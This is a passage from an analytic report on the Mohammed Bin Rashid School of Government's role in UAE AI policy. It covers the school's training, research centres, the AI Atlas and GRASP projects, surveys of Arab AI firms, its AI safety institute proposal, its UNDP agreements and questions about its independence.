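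The school trains officials who want a qualification in leadership or AI ethics, private-sector staff who deal with AI risks, and, through the UNESCO course, civil servants across the Arab world. Federal employees can apply for the open courses, but there is no published figure for how many do. The federal government has assigned the training of its chief AI officers to Birmingham, and that of its senior leaders and general workforce to MBZUAI, FAHR and the technology companies. On present evidence, the school trains officials alongside the federal programmes but does not deliver them.

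## The school's research and its role as adviser

The school may also influence national AI policy through its research. Its staff have surveyed AI companies, proposed a national AI safety institute and started to map how organisations use AI. Much of this work is about federal policy, but there is no public evidence that the minister, the AI Office or the Federal Authority has given the school a formal advisory role.

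### The Centre for the Future of Government

The Centre for the Future of Government studies AI governance, digital policy and the design of public institutions. Its director is Fadi Salem, who lectured on the 2018 course and also heads the school's Policy Research Department. The division between the centre and the department is unclear. MBRSG (2025) credits the centre with leading a large survey of AI firms, but the people who wrote the survey describe themselves as researchers in the department.

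Salem said in Al Bayan that the centre builds on more than 20 years of research at the school. He said it is developing partnerships with organisations including UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's commission for Western Asia. The centre also has research programmes with Google, Microsoft and Meta on AI adoption, digital transformation and online safety. These programmes have covered ten Arab countries so far. Al Bayan does not report how much the companies pay towards them.

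### The AI Atlas

The school announced a prototype of its AI Atlas in November 2026, during Dubai Future Week. The atlas is meant to be a reliable map of how government bodies and private companies use AI. Policymakers would use an interactive dashboard to sort projects by organisation, sector and stage of implementation. An official planning an AI system for clinics, for example, could find health projects already in operation and ask the bodies running them what had gone wrong.

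The school also plans to assess the projects' ethics, their contribution to development, and the effects they have had or could have. Al Bayan does not report the criteria or who would apply them. If the organisations assess themselves, the results will probably be favourable. The school already teaches IEEE's criteria for AI ethics and could use them here, but has not announced that it will.

Researchers from Stanford University and several unnamed public and private bodies in Dubai are taking part in the Atlas. Salma Alkhoudi, a research fellow at the school, lists Stanford as a second affiliation, but it is not known whether she works on the project.

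The Dubai Research, Development and Innovation Programme, part of the Dubai Future Foundation, backs the Atlas. Al Olama is the foundation's deputy managing director, which links him indirectly to the project, but no public document shows that he chose or directs it. The 2031 strategy made the federal council he chairs responsible for finding uses for AI in government. If the Atlas covered federal bodies, it could help the council with this, but its only announced government partners are in Dubai.

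### The AI safety project

Salem also mentioned a project to monitor AI safety around the world, without naming it. This is most likely GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), which matches the risks of AI to tools and methods for dealing with them. In principle, a regulator could look up a risk and find the available safeguards, and a risk with no match would show where more research is needed. "Monitoring" may overstate what GRASP does, since the project as described does not measure how safe particular AI systems are.

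GRASP began outside the UAE government. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, it expands Project SAFE, a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. The post credits support from the "Future of Life Initiative", probably the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Salem and Imane Bello of that institute co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI safety (Singer, Bello and colleagues, 2025).

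MBRSG invites policymakers, research organisations, AI developers, civil society groups and universities to take part in GRASP. There is no sign that the AI Office is involved or that the project is part of the 2031 strategy.

### The survey of small AI firms

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded a survey of small and medium-sized AI and digital firms in the Arab region. The school launched it in June 2024 at an AI retreat in Dubai, which the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence organised with the federal National Programme for Artificial Intelligence. The results were due later that year, according to Aletihad's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, Google collaborate to empower AI SMEs* (2024), but the regional report did not come out until December 2025.

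*Bridging the AI Divide*, by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, draws on a survey of 327 firms in ten countries, dozens of interviews, and a series of roundtables and workshops. The six Gulf states accounted for 68% of the firms, and the UAE alone for about a quarter. Tunisia accounted for 1.5%, or about five firms. The regional averages therefore mostly reflect the Gulf. Salem had publicly invited any AI or digital start-up in the region to respond, so the sample may favour firms with a strong interest in AI policy.

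The firms had mixed views of regulation:

- 22.6% said that it had raised their costs, and 21.2% that it had slowed innovation.
- 29.1% said that it had made AI in their country more secure and trustworthy, and 28.1% that it had opened up markets.
- 31.5% had run into problems with rules that differed between countries.

Most firms had started work on AI ethics but had not finished it. About 30% had fully introduced risk assessments for their AI systems, but only about 4% kept full records of AI decisions and data. Budgets were the most serious obstacle, with 16% of firms saying they highly limited this work, compared with 8% for a lack of expertise in AI ethics. But more firms reported at least some difficulty with expertise than with budgets.

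When asked to name the three government actions that would help them most, firms favoured investment in research and development (25.5%), education and training (24.4%) and clear, supportive regulation (22.3%). Since each firm could choose three, these are probably percentages of all answers rather than of firms. If so, far more than a quarter of firms may have wanted research funding.

Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem report the UAE results separately in *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*. Of the 81 firms, 99% were using or exploring generative AI, but only 9% had registered intellectual property abroad. Unlike firms elsewhere in the region, the UAE firms did not see internet access or power supply as obstacles to growth. They were more concerned about the cost of the chips, storage and local computing that AI needs.

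The two reports contradict each other on whether the UAE has adopted the OECD's AI Principles, an international set of standards for trustworthy AI. The UAE edition describes the country as a signatory, but in the regional report the same three authors write that Egypt and Saudi Arabia are the only Arab countries to have formally adopted the principles. The reports' accounts of government policy are therefore worth checking against official documents.

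### What the school recommends

The UAE edition recommends that the government:

- combine its ethics guidelines and the rules for separate sectors into one national framework
- set up an independent AI ethics council of academics, companies and civil society
- expand regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision
- reserve part of its technology purchasing for start-ups and help them to file patents abroad
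- put less emphasis on building large AI models and more on applying existing ones.

The proposed ethics council would also advise on aligning federal and local AI and data laws. This overlaps with the Federal Authority's later duty to align federal and local bodies, but the council would be independent, whereas the Federal Authority reports to the Cabinet.

MBRSG's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) proposes a UAE AI Safety Institute. It would research AI security, develop ways to verify that systems are safe, and coordinate with other countries. The school argues that the UAE has the advantages of strong cybersecurity, good relations with competing AI powers, and large state investments in AI through companies such as G42 and MGX.

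In 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed to expand AI infrastructure in the Emirates, with security obligations to stop the diversion of American technology. The school argued in its July 2025 brief that an institute would help the UAE meet those obligations and that safety work was falling behind construction. The Federal Authority's duties, announced eleven months later, did not include running such an institute.

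MBRSG's *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region* (2026) calls for clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI and closer alignment of rules across borders. It also covers the infrastructure, skills, research, capital and intellectual property that AI firms need. Its stated aim is to help Arab countries work within existing international rules while gaining more say over future ones.

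### Does the school advise on national AI policy?

No law, Cabinet decision or council seat on record gives the school a formal duty to advise on AI. The 2031 strategy assigns it no task, and no known account of the federal AI council lists a seat for it. MEED's *UAE approves international AI policy* credits two federal offices, one at the foreign ministry and the other Al Olama's, with developing the UAE's 2024 policy on international AI governance. Either office could have consulted the school informally, but there is no evidence that it did.

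Commissioned research would be a weaker tie, and the school has done something close to it with both the Dubai and federal governments. In March 2023 it launched a study of AI and the digital economy in Dubai, in partnership with Digital Dubai and Microsoft, according to Dubai Media Office's *MBRSG launches major report* (2023). MBRSG's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai* (2023) gives the study's ultimate aim as producing policy directions and recommendations. With Google's backing, the school and the Ministry of Economy unveiled a report the same year on the future of small businesses in the UAE. Neither government partner is known to have paid for or formally ordered the work. The federal report was also not done with the AI Office, and it was not about the national AI strategy.

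Most of the school's policy work belongs in a third group, research that it publishes and officials may read. The safety institute brief mentions no government client. In both survey reports, Alkhoudi and colleagues thank officials from Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar by name. The named UAE contributors work for bodies in Abu Dhabi and Sharjah, none for the AI Office. Other public bodies took part anonymously, so federal officials may have contributed. No federal document that cites the school's AI research has been found.

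On this evidence, the school advises the federal government on AI much as a think tank does. It makes specific proposals, but officials have no known duty to request or answer them.

### Two agreements with UNDP

The AI Office and the school each signed an agreement with UNDP, a year apart, at the annual government summit in Dubai. Abdallah Al Dardari, UNDP's director for the Arab states, signed both.

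The AI Office's agreement came first, in February 2024. Saqr bin Ghalib, the office's executive director, signed for the UAE. According to UNDP (2024), the two sides would use AI to support the UN's development goals, draw up ethical policies and data rules, and develop digital projects together. They would also share training in data science and machine learning.

The school's memorandum of understanding, which Al Marri signed in February 2025, covers research, training, and frameworks for evaluating the ethics of AI. UNDP (2025) reports one firm commitment, a joint platform for research and accredited training in digital and AI skills for policymakers. The notice gives no opening date or budget.

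Both agreements cover AI ethics and training in the Arab region, but the AI Office's focuses more on using and developing the technology, and the school's more on research and teaching officials. Neither the 2024 notice of the AI Office's agreement nor the 2025 notice of the school's mentions the other body, so the shared partner is not evidence that the two worked together. If anything, the school's separate agreement suggests that it deals with international organisations in its own right.

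### Independence

The school studies the policies of the government it belongs to. Its board includes a representative of the Dubai Digital Authority, the school's partner in the 2023 study.

Al Marri presents closeness to government as a strength. He says the centre connects research to governments' practical needs and produces studies and tools that help them make decisions. The survey, which drew on officials from several countries, gives this some support. The AI Atlas would also depend on public bodies' willingness to describe their projects, and an outside researcher might find that access harder to get.

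Company funding raises a separate concern because Google sells AI products to governments and has an interest in how they regulate AI. At the 2024 launch, its regional director of public policy said the grants were meant to promote independent research. Both survey reports carry a disclaimer that their views do not necessarily reflect those of the school or Google.org. The disclaimer cannot rule out influence over the choice of topic, so the content of the reports is a better test of their independence.

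The regional report warns that a few large technology companies, mostly American or Chinese, have too much control over AI, a message Google is unlikely to have requested. It also warns that widespread use of AI agents could undermine national policy goals and public trust unless safeguards are in place first. Four months after the report, the federal government set its 50% target for agentic AI.

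The UAE edition criticises its home government more gently. Alkhoudi and colleagues describe the cost of internet calls and virtual private networks, and restrictions on them, as a burden on start-ups. But they list predictive policing and AI-assisted surveillance among uses that "improve efficiency and citizen satisfaction", without discussing privacy or civil liberties there.

The school also has a commercial interest. The UAE edition reports a shortage of people skilled in AI ethics assurance, and the school sells a course in the subject. The shortage may well be real, but the school benefits if employers believe it is.

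No independent evaluation of the school's AI policy research has been found. UNDP called the school a "prestigious academic institution", but it did so as a partner announcing their agreement. Academic peer review is a stronger check, and *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which compares the Gulf states' national AI strategies, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Melodena Stephens works at the school, and her co-authors are at institutions in Kuwait and Bahrain. The school does not mention any comparable outside review in its own policy reports.
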